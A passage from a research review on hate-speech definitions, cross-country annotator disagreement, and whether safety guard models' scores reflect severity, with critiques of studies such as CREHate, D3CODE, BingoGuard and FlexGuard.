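Legal wording also left room for interpretation. Two judges saw no clear racial motive in the tweet "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall", but a third took the hashtag as a reference to the US-Mexico border and considered the tweet prosecutable.

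Korre trained four versions of BERT on each country's judgments to predict how many of three judges, from 0 to 3, would call a text prosecutable. The best model for each country was off by an average of 0.54 points for Greece, 0.44 for Italy and 0.48 for the United Kingdom. Always predicting 0 would give average errors of 0.76, 0.76 and 0.68, so the models had learned something. But Korre didn't test a model trained under one country's law on another country's judgments, which would have shown whether the three classifiers differed.

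Two larger language models, Qwen2 and Llama 3, judged the tweets after seeing 4, 8 or 12 examples, with or without the text of the law. Adding the law reduced the average error in 12 of 18 comparisons, but only Qwen2 on Italian law did better than always answering 0. A model given the text of a law may therefore still apply it poorly.

### One checklist for several definitions

*xList-Hate* tries to separate what a text contains from how a particular dataset defines hate speech. A language model answers ten yes/no questions about each text without seeing its answers to the others. The questions cover:

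- whether the text has a protected target, is hostile and contains a slur
- whether it dehumanises the group, blames it for wider problems or calls for its exclusion
- whether it threatens or wishes harm, or encourages violence
- whether the writer endorses the message, and whether a reasonable member of the group would feel attacked.

A decision tree, a short series of yes/no branches, then turns the ten answers into a verdict. The researchers train a separate tree on each dataset's labels. One dataset's tree might classify any insult to a protected group as hate speech, while another's might also require a threat. To adopt a new definition, a developer can keep the answers and retrain only the tree, as long as the ten questions cover everything the definition requires.

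The study compared checklists with ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns the labels directly from the text. It trained each of eight language models on one of three datasets, then tested it on that dataset and four others. The table averages the published results over the eight models. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training data | Checklist, same dataset | Checklist, other datasets | Fine-tuned, same dataset | Fine-tuned, other datasets |
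|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| HateXplain | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Stormfront | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Fine-tuned models lost about 10 points on other datasets after training on HateXplain or Stormfront, but less than 3 after training on Measuring Hate Speech, which is larger and more varied. The measure doesn't depend on a threshold, so adjusting the threshold for each dataset would not recover the loss. Differences in definition may explain part of the loss, but so may differences in topic, platform and the amount of training data.

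The paper concludes that checklists are more robust, mainly because they keep a larger share of their original score. That measure favours models with low original scores. A model that guessed at random on every dataset would keep 100 percent of its score. The smallest Llama model, trained on Measuring Hate Speech, kept 108 percent of its score with a checklist but scored 0.68 on the other datasets, compared with 0.85 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning scored higher than checklists on the other datasets in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and training data.

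However, checklists did better with five of the eight models trained on HateXplain and with three of those trained on Stormfront. They also usually beat asking the same model directly whether a text is hate speech. With the largest Gemma model, the score on HateXplain rose from 0.61 to 0.80. Some of that gain may come from the decision tree, which had learned from other datasets' labels, whereas the direct question used no labels.

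Tonneau and colleagues tested public hate speech classifiers and two language models on 240,000 tweets chosen at random from a single day. Average precision, a summary of precision at every level of recall, was 9.4 percent, compared with 40 percent on academic datasets. Less than 2 percent of the tweets in any language or country were hateful, and this rarity lowers average precision even when a model ranks tweets equally well. But definitions also seem to contribute to the errors. Nearly a third of the 50 tweets that the best models ranked as most hateful were offensive but not hateful under the study's guidelines.

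### Local prejudice and shared definitions

Guidelines written by local people don't necessarily protect everyone. The majority in a country may share a prejudice, and Wang and colleagues note that casual misogyny and transphobia are part of the traditions of some communities. The Italian law is a local definition, but by Korre's account it leaves out gender. The gig workers whom the Tamil researcher described would also be local. Maronikolakis and colleagues' two Kenyan annotators were both men, so Kenyan women had no say in which passages of abuse against them entered the dataset. Röttger and colleagues warn that a single definition can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in writing it. That applies within a country as well as between countries.

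Local definitions also make it hard to compare countries. If Kenyan guidelines count attacks on political parties as hate speech and German ones do not, a difference in the amount of labeled hate speech could come entirely from the guidelines.

Tonneau and colleagues used one set of prescriptive guidelines for eight languages and four countries. They found that 1.7 percent of tweets from India were hateful, compared with 0.3 percent from Nigeria and 0.2 percent from Kenya. This ranking depends on the shared definition of hate. In German, 1.0 percent of tweets were hateful, but 66 percent of that hate was political, so a definition that excluded political hate would lower the figure to about 0.3 percent.

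A fair comparison also requires choosing texts in a similar way. Maronikolakis and colleagues used the same three labels in every country, and annotators called 27 percent of the Indian passages dangerous but only 0.3 percent of the German ones. The paper attributes the low German figure to stricter regulation of speech. But the annotators also chose which passages to collect, so the difference may partly reflect what a few people in each country were looking for.

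Annotators can interpret the same guidelines differently. In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had annotators in India, Kenya and Nigeria label YouTube comments as negative, positive or neutral about gender, or as not about gender. The guidelines classify restrictive gender norms as negative, along with "benevolent sexism", which sounds kind but stereotypes women. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 in India, 0.72 in Kenya and 0.47 in Nigeria. Nigerian annotators often disagreed about phrases such as "man must hustle", which can be a plain description, encouragement or a stereotype. With only three annotators per country, the gap may reflect differences between individuals more than differences between countries.

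In both *GENDIS* and XtremeSpeech, classifiers trained on data from one country also transferred poorly to the others, even though each project used the same categories in every country. Poor transfer between datasets is therefore weak evidence that their definitions differ, because differences in language, slang and targets can also cause it.

A shared definition can leave room for local detail. Tonneau and colleagues had annotators type in the target of each hateful tweet instead of choosing from a list. Casteism appeared only in the Indian tweets and was so rare that the published chart grouped it under "Other". Because the annotators had written it down, researchers could still find it without rereading the tweets.

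## Do people in different cultures draw the line in different places, and which schemes can record it?

Annotators in different countries may label the same text differently, even when they use the same definition. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) had people in five countries label the same posts as hate or non-hate. One post was a joke about trees serving as public transport in Harlem. Majorities in Australia, Britain, Singapore and the United States called it hateful, but the majority in South Africa did not. South Africans may be slower to call any joke hate speech, may find this kind of joke milder than people elsewhere do, or may not know that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York.

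### Three causes that look alike

Each of those explanations is an example of a more general cause:

- **Threshold:** People in both countries rank texts the same way, but in one country it takes a more severe text before they object.
- **Ordering:** People in the two countries disagree about which texts are worse.
- **Comprehension:** People in one country miss a reference, a slang word or a stereotype.

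The table applies these causes to four invented texts: a call to burn down a refugee hostel, a comparison of migrants to vermin, a coded insult and a joke about accents. People in country X grade them 4, 3, 2 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, and consider a text harmful if its grade is 2 or higher. Each row shows the answers in country Y, in the same order, if only one thing differs between the countries.

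| What differs in country Y | Yes/no labels | Grades | Grades with an "I do not understand" option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes, yes, yes, no | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Threshold | yes, yes, no, no | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Ordering | yes, yes, no, no | 4, 3, 0, 1 | 4, 3, 0, 1 |
| Comprehension | yes, yes, no, no | 4, 3, 0, 1 | 4, 3, "I do not understand", 1 |

The yes/no labels are identical for all three causes. The grades show the difference in thresholds, because every grade drops by one and the order stays the same. But people who miss the coded insult and people who understand it but find it harmless both give it a 0, so only the extra option can be used to distinguish them.

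Yes/no labels on many texts do offer one clue, which is the direction of the disagreements. As with annotators A, B and C, a difference in thresholds can only produce disagreements in one direction. If they run in both directions, some must come from differences in how people rank the texts, from comprehension or from noise.

### English posts in five countries

Lee and colleagues' dataset, CREHate, has 1,580 English posts. An older, mostly American collection supplied 980 of them, and the other 600 come from Reddit and YouTube pages in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. About 1,060 people labelled the posts. Each post had five annotators from each country, and their majority vote decided that country's label.

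The labels from all five countries matched on 56 percent of posts. For pairs of countries, the labels matched on an average of 79 percent, from 74 percent for Singapore and South Africa to 84 percent for Australia and Britain.

To see how much disagreement comes from individuals, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two panels of five from each post's 25 annotators, ignoring nationality. These mixed panels disagreed on about 19 percent of posts, while two countries disagreed on 21 percent on average. The difference is statistically significant but small. Some of the disagreement between mixed panels also comes from differences between countries, so the true effect of country is probably somewhat larger.

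In eight of the ten country pairs, annotators from one country labeled posts hateful significantly more often than annotators from the other. Different thresholds would produce this pattern, but the other two causes could too.

Lee and colleagues also found that culturally distant countries agreed less, with a correlation of −0.66 between cultural distance and agreement across the ten pairs. However, the four pairs that include Singapore all have a cultural distance above 2, and the other six are below 0.5, so the correlation mostly shows that Singapore's labels were unusual. Among those four pairs, Singapore and South Africa are the closest culturally but agreed least.

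Singapore's labels may be unusual partly because of recruitment. Its annotators came from one crowdsourcing platform, the Americans from a second, where the task was limited to highly experienced workers, and everyone else from a third. The annotators' ages also differed, with 73 percent of the South Africans in their twenties compared with 3 percent of the Americans. *Who and What?* (2026) found that hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more, so apparent differences between countries could partly reflect age.

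In the guidelines, annotators were also asked to consider how people of their own nationality would see each post. The labels therefore partly record what annotators believe about their compatriots, which could make each country look more uniform than it is.

### The same memes in five languages

For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) translated the captions of 300 memes so that people in five countries could judge them in their own languages. At least five native speakers labelled each version as hate speech or not, and 445 people took part in total. The share of memes labelled hateful was 51 percent in the United States, 55 percent in Mexico, 59 percent in Germany, 60 percent in India and 63 percent in China.

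Pairs of countries agreed on 74 percent of memes on average, compared with 79 percent for randomly mixed panels. The United States and Germany agreed most (78 percent), and the United States and India least (67 percent).

These figures allow a rough test of whether different thresholds alone could explain the disagreement. Indian annotators called 9 percentage points more of the memes hateful than Americans did. Randomly mixed panels already disagree on 21 percent of the memes. If judgments are normally distributed, a threshold difference large enough to produce that 9-point gap would raise disagreement to only about 22 percent, but American and Indian annotators disagree on 33 percent. Something else must separate them, such as how they rank the memes by hatefulness or how well they understand them. The same calculation gives about 22 percent for the United States and Germany, which matches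 their actual disagreement, so thresholds and noise could account for all of it.

Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain the disagreements. Sensitivity around minorities and differing social norms, which could affect either thresholds or ordering, accounted for 54 percent of the explanations. Another 31 percent involved historical or political context, or stereotypes that don't exist in one of the countries. These are closer to differences in comprehension. Translation errors made up 5 percent, and the remaining 10 percent were ambiguous.

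Only the German annotators labelled a meme about arriving in Cologne "just in time" for New Year as hate speech. On New Year's Eve 2015, people in Cologne reported hundreds of sexual offences, which set off a dispute over Germany's refugee policy. Someone who didn't know this context would see a harmless joke about a party.

### Offensiveness ratings from 21 countries

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate 4,554 English comments. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and had an explicit option to say they didn't understand a comment. At least three people from every region rated each comment.

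*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, average offensiveness was highest in the Arab region (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam), at 0.80 each. The largest gap between regions, 0.39 points, is about a third of the typical spread of ratings within a region.

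Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9 percent for country and 0.7 percent for region. An earlier study, *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual* (2018), reached a similar conclusion from 18,125 toxicity ratings by crowd workers in 50 countries.

These percentages describe how high people's ratings are overall, which is closest to a difference in thresholds. If two regions had the same average rating but ranked the comments in opposite orders, the region percentage would be zero and the disagreement would count as unexplained variation. Small percentages for country and region therefore don't show that people everywhere rank comments the same way.

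Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language. Regional differences were smaller in this group but still significant. Similarly, Röttger and colleagues found that a short definition did little to increase agreement among annotators.

Davani and colleagues also gave everyone a questionnaire about six moral values. Two of them, care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination), helped explain the regional differences. People who scored one point above their country's average on care, on a scale from 1 to 5, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the increase was 0.05.

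The published version of the study (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) concludes that moral values matter far more than region, but its results support this less clearly. Matching the gap between the Arab region and Oceania would take a difference of 2.8 points in care, which is most of that scale. A country's average level of care had no significant effect, but its estimated effect was larger than the individual one (0.27 points), and an estimate based on only 21 countries is imprecise.

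### Do people rank harms differently?

Ratings of some comments in D3CODE suggest that regions differ in which comments they find more offensive. One comment dares Trump supporters to defend a "child predator Christian". Most raters in Oceania called it offensive and most in the Arab region did not, although the Arab region gave higher ratings overall. A difference in thresholds alone would produce the opposite result. But Davani and colleagues chose this comment because it was among the most disputed, and each region may have had only three raters for it, so the result could be due to chance.

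Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, provide better evidence. They surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, the United States, Turkey and Vietnam about 66 types of harmful content. Each participant read descriptions of 33 of these types, such as a post calling people from a certain country insects. For each type, participants said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. They could enter any amount, so the scale had no upper limit.

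In every country, severity rose roughly exponentially from the mildest type of harm to the worst. But countries differed significantly in which types people considered worse. Setting a separate threshold for each country couldn't correct for this.

Jiang and colleagues' study can't show whether people in some countries are stricter overall. To make answers comparable across currencies and personal ideas of a large fine, they rescaled each person's answers so that the lowest amount became 0 and the highest became 550,000. This keeps each person's ranking but removes any general tendency to punish more or less.

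### Who says they don't understand?

In D3CODE, people in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose "I do not understand this message" for an average of 6 percent of comments. The figure was 4 percent in the Indian cultural sphere (India and Singapore), 3 percent in the Arab region and Latin America, and 2 percent in the Sinosphere and Sub-Saharan Africa.

Participants reported less confusion where fewer people speak English as a first language. All participants had described their English as highly proficient, so some may have been reluctant to admit confusion. Native speakers may also be better at noticing that a comment refers to something they don't know. A low rate of reported confusion is therefore not evidence of good comprehension. People who miss a coded insult and believe they have understood the text also won't use the option to report confusion.

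CREHate let annotators answer "I don't know", but its instructions asked them to choose one of the other two labels if possible and warned that the researchers might reject work that used this option repeatedly. Australians still chose it for 14 percent of their answers on South African posts and 5 percent on Australian ones. On Singaporean posts, British annotators chose it for 10 percent of their answers and Singaporeans for 3 percent. Comparing one country's annotators across different posts is more informative than comparing countries, because the annotators' general willingness to admit confusion should stay about the same.

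Neither team kept these answers in its main results. Lee and colleagues collected five "hate" or "non-hate" labels per country for every post, and Davani and colleagues removed the "I do not understand" answers before analysing the ratings. A country's label for a post therefore doesn't show how many people had trouble understanding it.

### Scale habits and sensitivity to severity

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, try to separate raters' scale habits, such as a preference for high numbers, from what they call responsiveness to severity. They compare a group's scores with safe/unsafe verdicts on the same items, made either by trained experts or by crowd raters outside the group.

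The first is ordering. If P(s) is the share of items with score s that the reference calls unsafe, P(s) should rise with every step up the scale. For each score s, the method calculates:

Σ [P(s) − highest of P(0) to P(i)], for i from 0 to s − 1

The result is the sum of the totals for all scores divided by the maximum possible, 6 on a five-level scale. It falls when a higher score has a lower unsafe share.

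The second ability is telling levels apart. The measure equals the chance that a random unsafe item scores higher than a random safe one, with ties counted as failures.

For example, suppose experts label 10 images safe and 10 unsafe. Rater P gives a 0 to six safe images, a 1 to three safe and three unsafe images, and a 2 to one safe and seven unsafe images. Rater Q scores every image one point higher than P does. Rater R swaps P's 1s and 2s.

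| Rater | Average score | Ordering | Telling levels apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.1 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Q | 2.1 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| R | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.63 |

Q's average is a full point above P's, but both measures are the same, because Q only has a different habit. R's average is close to P's, but R's highest score is a poor guide to harm. (All three have low ordering results partly because they leave two of the five levels unused.)

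The separation is incomplete because some habits also destroy information. If Q could not rate above 2, Q would give a 2 to every image that P rated 1 or 2, and Q's ratings would no longer distinguish those images.

Mishra and colleagues applied the method to harm ratings of AI-generated images, grouping raters by ethnicity, age and gender. Measured against the experts' verdicts, Latinx and East Asian raters scored lowest on ordering but told levels apart about as well as other groups. On sexual images, for example, Latinx raters scored 0.34 on ordering and 0.62 on telling levels apart, while white raters scored 0.45 and 0.64. A yes/no question would probably have missed most of this difference.

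Black rater groups scored lowest on both measures when judged against other crowd raters, but they did not stand out in this way against the experts. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the experts' guidelines cover harms to marginalised groups that the crowd's collective judgment misses.

They also analysed the toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected. Groups for whom religion was important and LGBTQ+ groups had lower ordering results. Groups aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined results.

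A low result shows only that a group's scores differ from the reference. The group may be careless, miss allusions or rank harms differently for good reasons. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups and recommend reading the disputed items. But they also recommend choosing the most responsive raters within each group, which would favour members who already agree with the reference.

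### Is nationality a good stand-in for culture?

All three cross-country datasets sort people by country or region, although many countries contain several cultures. CREHate describes all of its Singaporean annotators as Asian, a category that combines Singapore's Chinese, Malay and Indian communities. D3CODE has no data on caste. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) used language models to label online hate in three languages in Singapore and found that the targets differed between the language communities. That study concerns what people write, but readers in those communities may also differ in which insults they recognise.

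Cai and Zafarani (2025), in *Seeing Hate Differently*, reanalysed CREHate and found that two Singaporeans agreed less often than a Singaporean and an American. Singaporeans may still share a view, because more frequent labelling mistakes could produce the same result. If everyone had the same view, but Singaporeans gave the wrong answer by mistake 20 percent of the time and Americans 10 percent, two Singaporeans would agree on 68 percent of posts, and a Singaporean and an American on 74 percent.

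Other results suggest more directly that group membership does little to predict an individual's labels. Cai and Zafarani trained a model to predict each annotator's label from the post and background details such as nationality, religion and gender. It was right 77.4 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent without the background details. In a separate test with Llama 2, an older language model, adding those details to the prompt slightly lowered accuracy, from 57.2 to 56.8 percent. Adding examples of the annotator's earlier labels raised it to 61.5 percent.

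Regions in D3CODE differ in how much their annotators agree with each other. In Sub-Saharan Africa, agreement within the region was 36 percent higher than agreement with outsiders, while in the Sinosphere there was no difference. Even within regions, reliability was only 0.09 to 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Nationality can still be useful when a platform must set one rule per country. But national averages hide minorities, and the way a study recruits people can exaggerate the differences between countries. Bui and colleagues, for example, accepted only people who identified with a single culture, which left out those most likely to fall between the national averages.

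### Does a 3 mean the same everywhere?

The Arab region's high average in D3CODE could come from a lower threshold for offence or from a habit of choosing higher numbers. Either would raise every grade by the same amount, as set out in the table of three causes. A Rasch adjustment for strict and lenient raters would remove this shift but wouldn't show which explanation was right.

Asking people for both a grade and a decision, such as whether a platform should remove the text, would help explain differences between countries. People in two countries who grade texts differently but want the same ones removed probably use the numbers differently, while those who give the same grades but want different texts removed have different thresholds for removal. CREHate and Multi3Hate collected only labels, and D3CODE collected only grades, so none of them allows this comparison.

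## What do classifiers learn from binary labels that they would not learn from graded ones?

A classifier trained on yes/no labels still gives each text a score between 0 and 1. If that score rose with severity, a platform could raise or lower its threshold without paying for graded labels. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from guard models, which several teams have tested on texts graded for severity.

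### What the score measures

Many guard models are language models that answer "safe" or "unsafe". The model assigns a number to each of the two words, and the score is the probability of "unsafe" when those are the only options:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(u − s))

Here u is the number for "unsafe" and s is the number for "safe". When a training text is labelled "unsafe", training reduces −log p, which approaches 0 only as p approaches 1. In the invented dataset, the complaint about migrants who "don't want to work" and the call to burn down a hostel have the same label, so training pushes both scores towards 1. A lower score for the complaint would mean that it is harder for the model to classify, perhaps because similar texts are sometimes labelled "safe".

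The score therefore measures confidence, often poorly. Confidence is calibrated if answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. It grouped each model's answers by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers. Suppose a model gives 80 answers with 95 percent confidence and gets 68 (85 percent) right, then gives 20 answers with 60 percent confidence and gets 12 (60 percent) right. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8 percentage points.

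Liu and colleagues found average errors of at least 14.4 points for prompts and 11.4 for responses. Most models gave the majority of their answers with more than 90 percent confidence, far more often than their accuracy justified. Newer guard models have similar problems. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which used a different mix of datasets, Llama Guard 4 had an average error of 12.7 points and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had one of 13.8. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest error, at 8.8.

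Better calibration would not make a classifier's confidence a measure of severity. A perfectly calibrated classifier that predicted every label in the invented dataset correctly would give each text labelled "hateful" a score of 1, regardless of its severity.

### Detecting mild and severe harm

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested guard models on 988 responses graded for severity. Its scheme covers 11 topics, from weapons to privacy, each with a safe level and four levels of harm. The level depends on seven considerations, including whether the response discusses something harmful, gives instructions for it or endorses it, whether it affects one person or a group, and how graphic it is.

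For hate, level 1 covers neutral mentions of identity groups, such as official statistics. Level 2 covers stereotypes, level 3 insults and dehumanisation, and level 4 content that promotes hatred or action against a group. If a chatbot wrote the post about migrants, an annotator could reasonably choose level 2 because the post is a stereotype. But the examples for level 3 include opinions based on stereotypes, so another annotator could choose level 3.

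Six annotators labelled a sample of 200 responses, with each response labelled by at least three of them. Ordinal Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67, roughly the minimum that Krippendorff accepts where some uncertainty is tolerable. Fleiss' kappa, which treats all disagreements as equally serious, was 0.53. The gap suggests that many disagreements were between neighbouring levels.

The table shows the percentage of responses at each level that each model flagged as unsafe.

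| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 8.5 | 39.7 | 73.4 | 65.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| MD-Judge | 17.2 | 62.3 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| WildGuard | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7 | 69.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| BingoGuard | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 |

The low rates at level 1 may only mean that the models have a higher threshold for harm, since many policies would call these responses safe. Few platforms, for example, would want a guard model to block neutral statistics about an ethnic group. Yin and colleagues left level 1 out of their own model's safe/unsafe training because including it hurt results on other test sets, and they suggest that other policies treat such responses as safe.

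The models differ most at level 2, where detection ranges from 40 to 75 percent. Detection hardly changes between levels 3 and 4, except for Llama Guard 2, where it falls by almost eight points. A model's yes/no answers therefore give some information about severity near its threshold, but very little above it. The invented vote shares had the same weakness, because nearly everyone objected to both the vermin comparison and the call to arson.

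### Confidence among flagged responses

Yin and colleagues also compared severity with the probability that classifiers assigned to "unsafe". Llama Guard 3 and BingoGuard had average probabilities above 0.9 at every severity level. For Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge, the average did not rise steadily with severity.

These averages probably cover only the responses that a model flagged. Llama Guard 3 flagged 10.2 percent of level 1 responses. If it gave "unsafe" a probability below 0.5 for the rest, its average over all of level 1 could not be higher than about 0.55. If the averages do cover only flagged responses, they suggest that a model's confidence is a poor guide to severity once it has flagged a response. The score could still help separate severe responses from mild ones over the full range, because models are much more likely to flag the severe ones.

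A comparison of responses to the same query supports this more moderate reading. For 279 queries with several responses, Yin and colleagues checked whether the classifiers' probabilities ranked the responses by severity. The ranking was wrong for 56 queries with Llama Guard 3, 70 with MD-Judge and 80 with BingoGuard, so it was right for 71 to 80 percent of queries. A coin toss would correctly rank two responses half the time. On this measure, the probabilities track severity clearly better than chance, although Yin and colleagues call the link weak.

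BingoGuard had the most ranking errors of the three, although it was the only one trained on severity levels. It learned to give a safe/unsafe verdict and a severity level as separate tasks, and the probability comes from the verdict. Teaching a model about severity evidently doesn't guarantee that its safe/unsafe score will reflect severity.

### Did severity labels improve detection?

*BingoGuard* says in its abstract that including severity levels in training significantly improves detection. To check this, Yin and colleagues trained the model with and without the severity task. The table shows average F1 on three public sets of responses and the detection rate on their own test set.

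| Model | Public sets, with severity | Public sets, without | Own test set, with severity | Own test set, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BingoGuard, 8 billion parameters | 84.1 | 84.5 | 79.2 | 78.9 |
| BingoGuard, 3 billion parameters | 82.9 | 83.1 | 76.4 | 76.7 |

Removing the severity labels slightly improved three of the four results, and none changed by more than 0.4 points. The body of the paper says that the severity task has little or no effect on detection, which contradicts the abstract. Replacing easy training examples with harmful responses that an earlier version of the model had missed helped more, raising the larger model's F1 on the public sets by 2.0 points and its detection rate by 3.3 points. The abstract may be referring to this wider range of examples, but a developer could also give such examples binary labels.

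The experiment is also a weak test of graded labels. Only 2,600 of the 54,897 training examples, or about 5 percent, were for the severity task, and they were added to the binary labels instead of replacing them. A much larger share of graded examples might have had more effect.

Binary labels seemed to help with severity. A model trained on the severity task alone had a macro-F1 of 69.3 when predicting levels, compared with 78.4 for a model also trained on the binary task. The second model saw about 20 times as many examples, so quantity alone may explain the gain. Still, a developer who can afford only a few thousand graded texts may get better severity predictions by adding many texts with binary labels.

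### Scores for suicide risk

In some settings, the right response depends on the degree of risk. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) asked whether moderation scores can separate levels of suicide risk. A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from a Reddit crisis forum into four levels: no sign of personal risk; passive suicidal thoughts or serious distress; active suicidal thoughts with signs of planning; and an attempt or imminent danger. A person at the second level may need support and a follow-up appointment, while someone at the fourth needs emergency care.

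OpenAI's moderation service gives each post continuous scores for self-harm. Its main score rose with severity on average, but the scores for neighbouring severity levels overlapped heavily, especially in the middle of the scale. Krishnan and colleagues combined the scores and chose three cut points to give four levels. This method had a macro-F1 of 0.395, compared with 0.238 for random guessing. It put 69 of the 123 third-level posts and 21 of the 54 second-level posts into the emergency level.

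The same scores were better at separating the two lower levels from the two upper ones, with an F1 of 0.860. But 65 percent of the posts were in the upper two levels, so a program that put every post there would have an F1 of 0.79. A second set had 405 sentences written by a clinician, a third of them in the upper two levels. On that set, the moderation scores had an F1 of 0.40 to 0.43, below the 0.50 for putting every sentence in the upper two levels.

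Claude Haiku 4.5, a general language model, reached a macro-F1 of 0.562 on the Reddit posts when given the psychiatrist's definitions of the four levels. Classifiers trained on the graded labels did worse. The best, which used a language model trained on mental health forums, reached 0.487, and a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.400, barely better than the moderation scores. These classifiers had only about 400 training posts at a time and treated the levels as unordered categories. Graded labels are evidently not enough when there are few labeled posts and the classifier ignores the order of the levels.

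The study has several limitations as evidence about moderation scores. Krishnan and colleagues chose the cut points by eye, so better ones might separate the levels more accurately. The psychiatrist who labelled the posts also wrote the definitions given to the language models, which put those models at an advantage. (Two other psychiatrists relabelled 20 posts, and their labels never differed from the originals by more than one level.) Every post came from a crisis forum, so the results don't show how well the service finds such posts among ordinary ones, which is closer to its intended use. The study also compares finished products, and OpenAI's training labels may not have been purely binary.

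### Invented grades and real ones

Ding and colleagues tested more directly what a model learns from different labels. They trained several versions of FlexGuard, their model that scores severity from 0 to 100, on different targets. They then tested each version on FlexBench's three safety standards, with a separate threshold for each standard.

One version learned only from the labels "safe" and "unsafe". A second learned from continuous scores that Ding and colleagues generated from those labels by drawing random numbers, which averaged 20 for safe texts and 80 for unsafe ones. A third learned from scores that a language model gave each text using a detailed rubric.

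In the rubric for discrimination, a claim that people from a certain place are unreliable scores 45 to 50, and a call to kill the members of a group scores 95 to 100. The table applies the three kinds of target to two of the invented texts, assuming both are labeled "unsafe".

| Text | Binary target | Invented score | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They don't want to work, and we pay for them" | unsafe | random, around 80 | about 48 |
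| Call to burn down the hostel tonight | unsafe | random, around 80 | about 97 |

The invented scores look like grades but contain no information about severity. If a text has a probability p of being labelled unsafe, the average of its invented score is:

80p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 60p

The best possible prediction is therefore the binary model's probability, rescaled to run from 20 to 80. Rescaling keeps the texts in the same order, so no choice of threshold could make this prediction more useful than the original probability.

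The next table shows F1 averaged over the three standards.

| Training | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Binary labels | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Scores invented from binary labels | 64.6 | 58.5 |
| Rubric scores, corrected with the binary labels | 77.9 | 77.7 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning for the type of harm only | 69.7 | 65.8 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning for type and score (full FlexGuard) | 81.8 | 80.3 |

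(The paper also lists a version trained on uncorrected rubric scores. Its reported average on prompts, 67.0, is below its reported minimum of 73.1, which is impossible, so the table leaves it out.)

The invented scores raised F1 by 0.2 points on prompts and lowered it by 6 on responses. The drop may have occurred because FlexGuard writes its score as text, and a language model trained on random targets can learn to write random scores. These targets typically varied by about 12 points around their average, so a model that learned to reproduce that variation could place two equally harmful texts on opposite sides of a threshold by chance.

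### How much came from reinforcement learning?

In the final stage of training, the model writes several answers for each text, and the training procedure makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. The reward has two parts. The model gains or loses one point for the type of harm, and it receives up to two points for its score:

2 − 4 × |predicted score − target| / largest possible error

If the target is 90, the largest possible error is 90. A prediction of 80 scores 1.56 points and a prediction of 40 scores −0.22, so rating an extreme text as moderate lowers a model's score much more than being slightly off.

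F1 rose by 17.5 points on prompts and 15.7 on responses from binary training to the full method. Reinforcement learning accounts for 3.9 and 2.6 of those points, or 22 and 17 percent of the gain. The rest came earlier, when the model learned from the corrected rubric scores. Ding and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as the largest additional gain, but their figures do not support this.

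Even the smaller gain, from reinforcement learning, depended on rewarding accurate graded scores. When the reward covered only the type of harm, F1 fell by 8 points on prompts and 12 on responses, where it was nearly as low as with binary training.

However, the third version of the model also learned to name the type of harm and write out its reasoning, both copied from a stronger language model, while the binary version learned only to answer with one of two words. Some of the 13-point gain may come from that extra material. Isolating the effect of the grades would require training the binary version on the same written reasoning, with a yes/no verdict at the end.

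The reasoning is not always a reliable account of the score, either. In the paper's showcase example, the reasoning derives FlexGuard's score of 94 by adding points to a base of 80, but the rubric only has bases of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

The binary version was also a weak baseline. When Ding and colleagues chose thresholds in the same way for WildGuard, an existing safe/unsafe classifier, it had an average F1 of 70.8 on FlexBench's prompts, 6.5 points higher than their own binary version. The 17.5-point gain therefore probably exaggerates the advantage over a well-trained binary model.

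### Comparing F1 across standards

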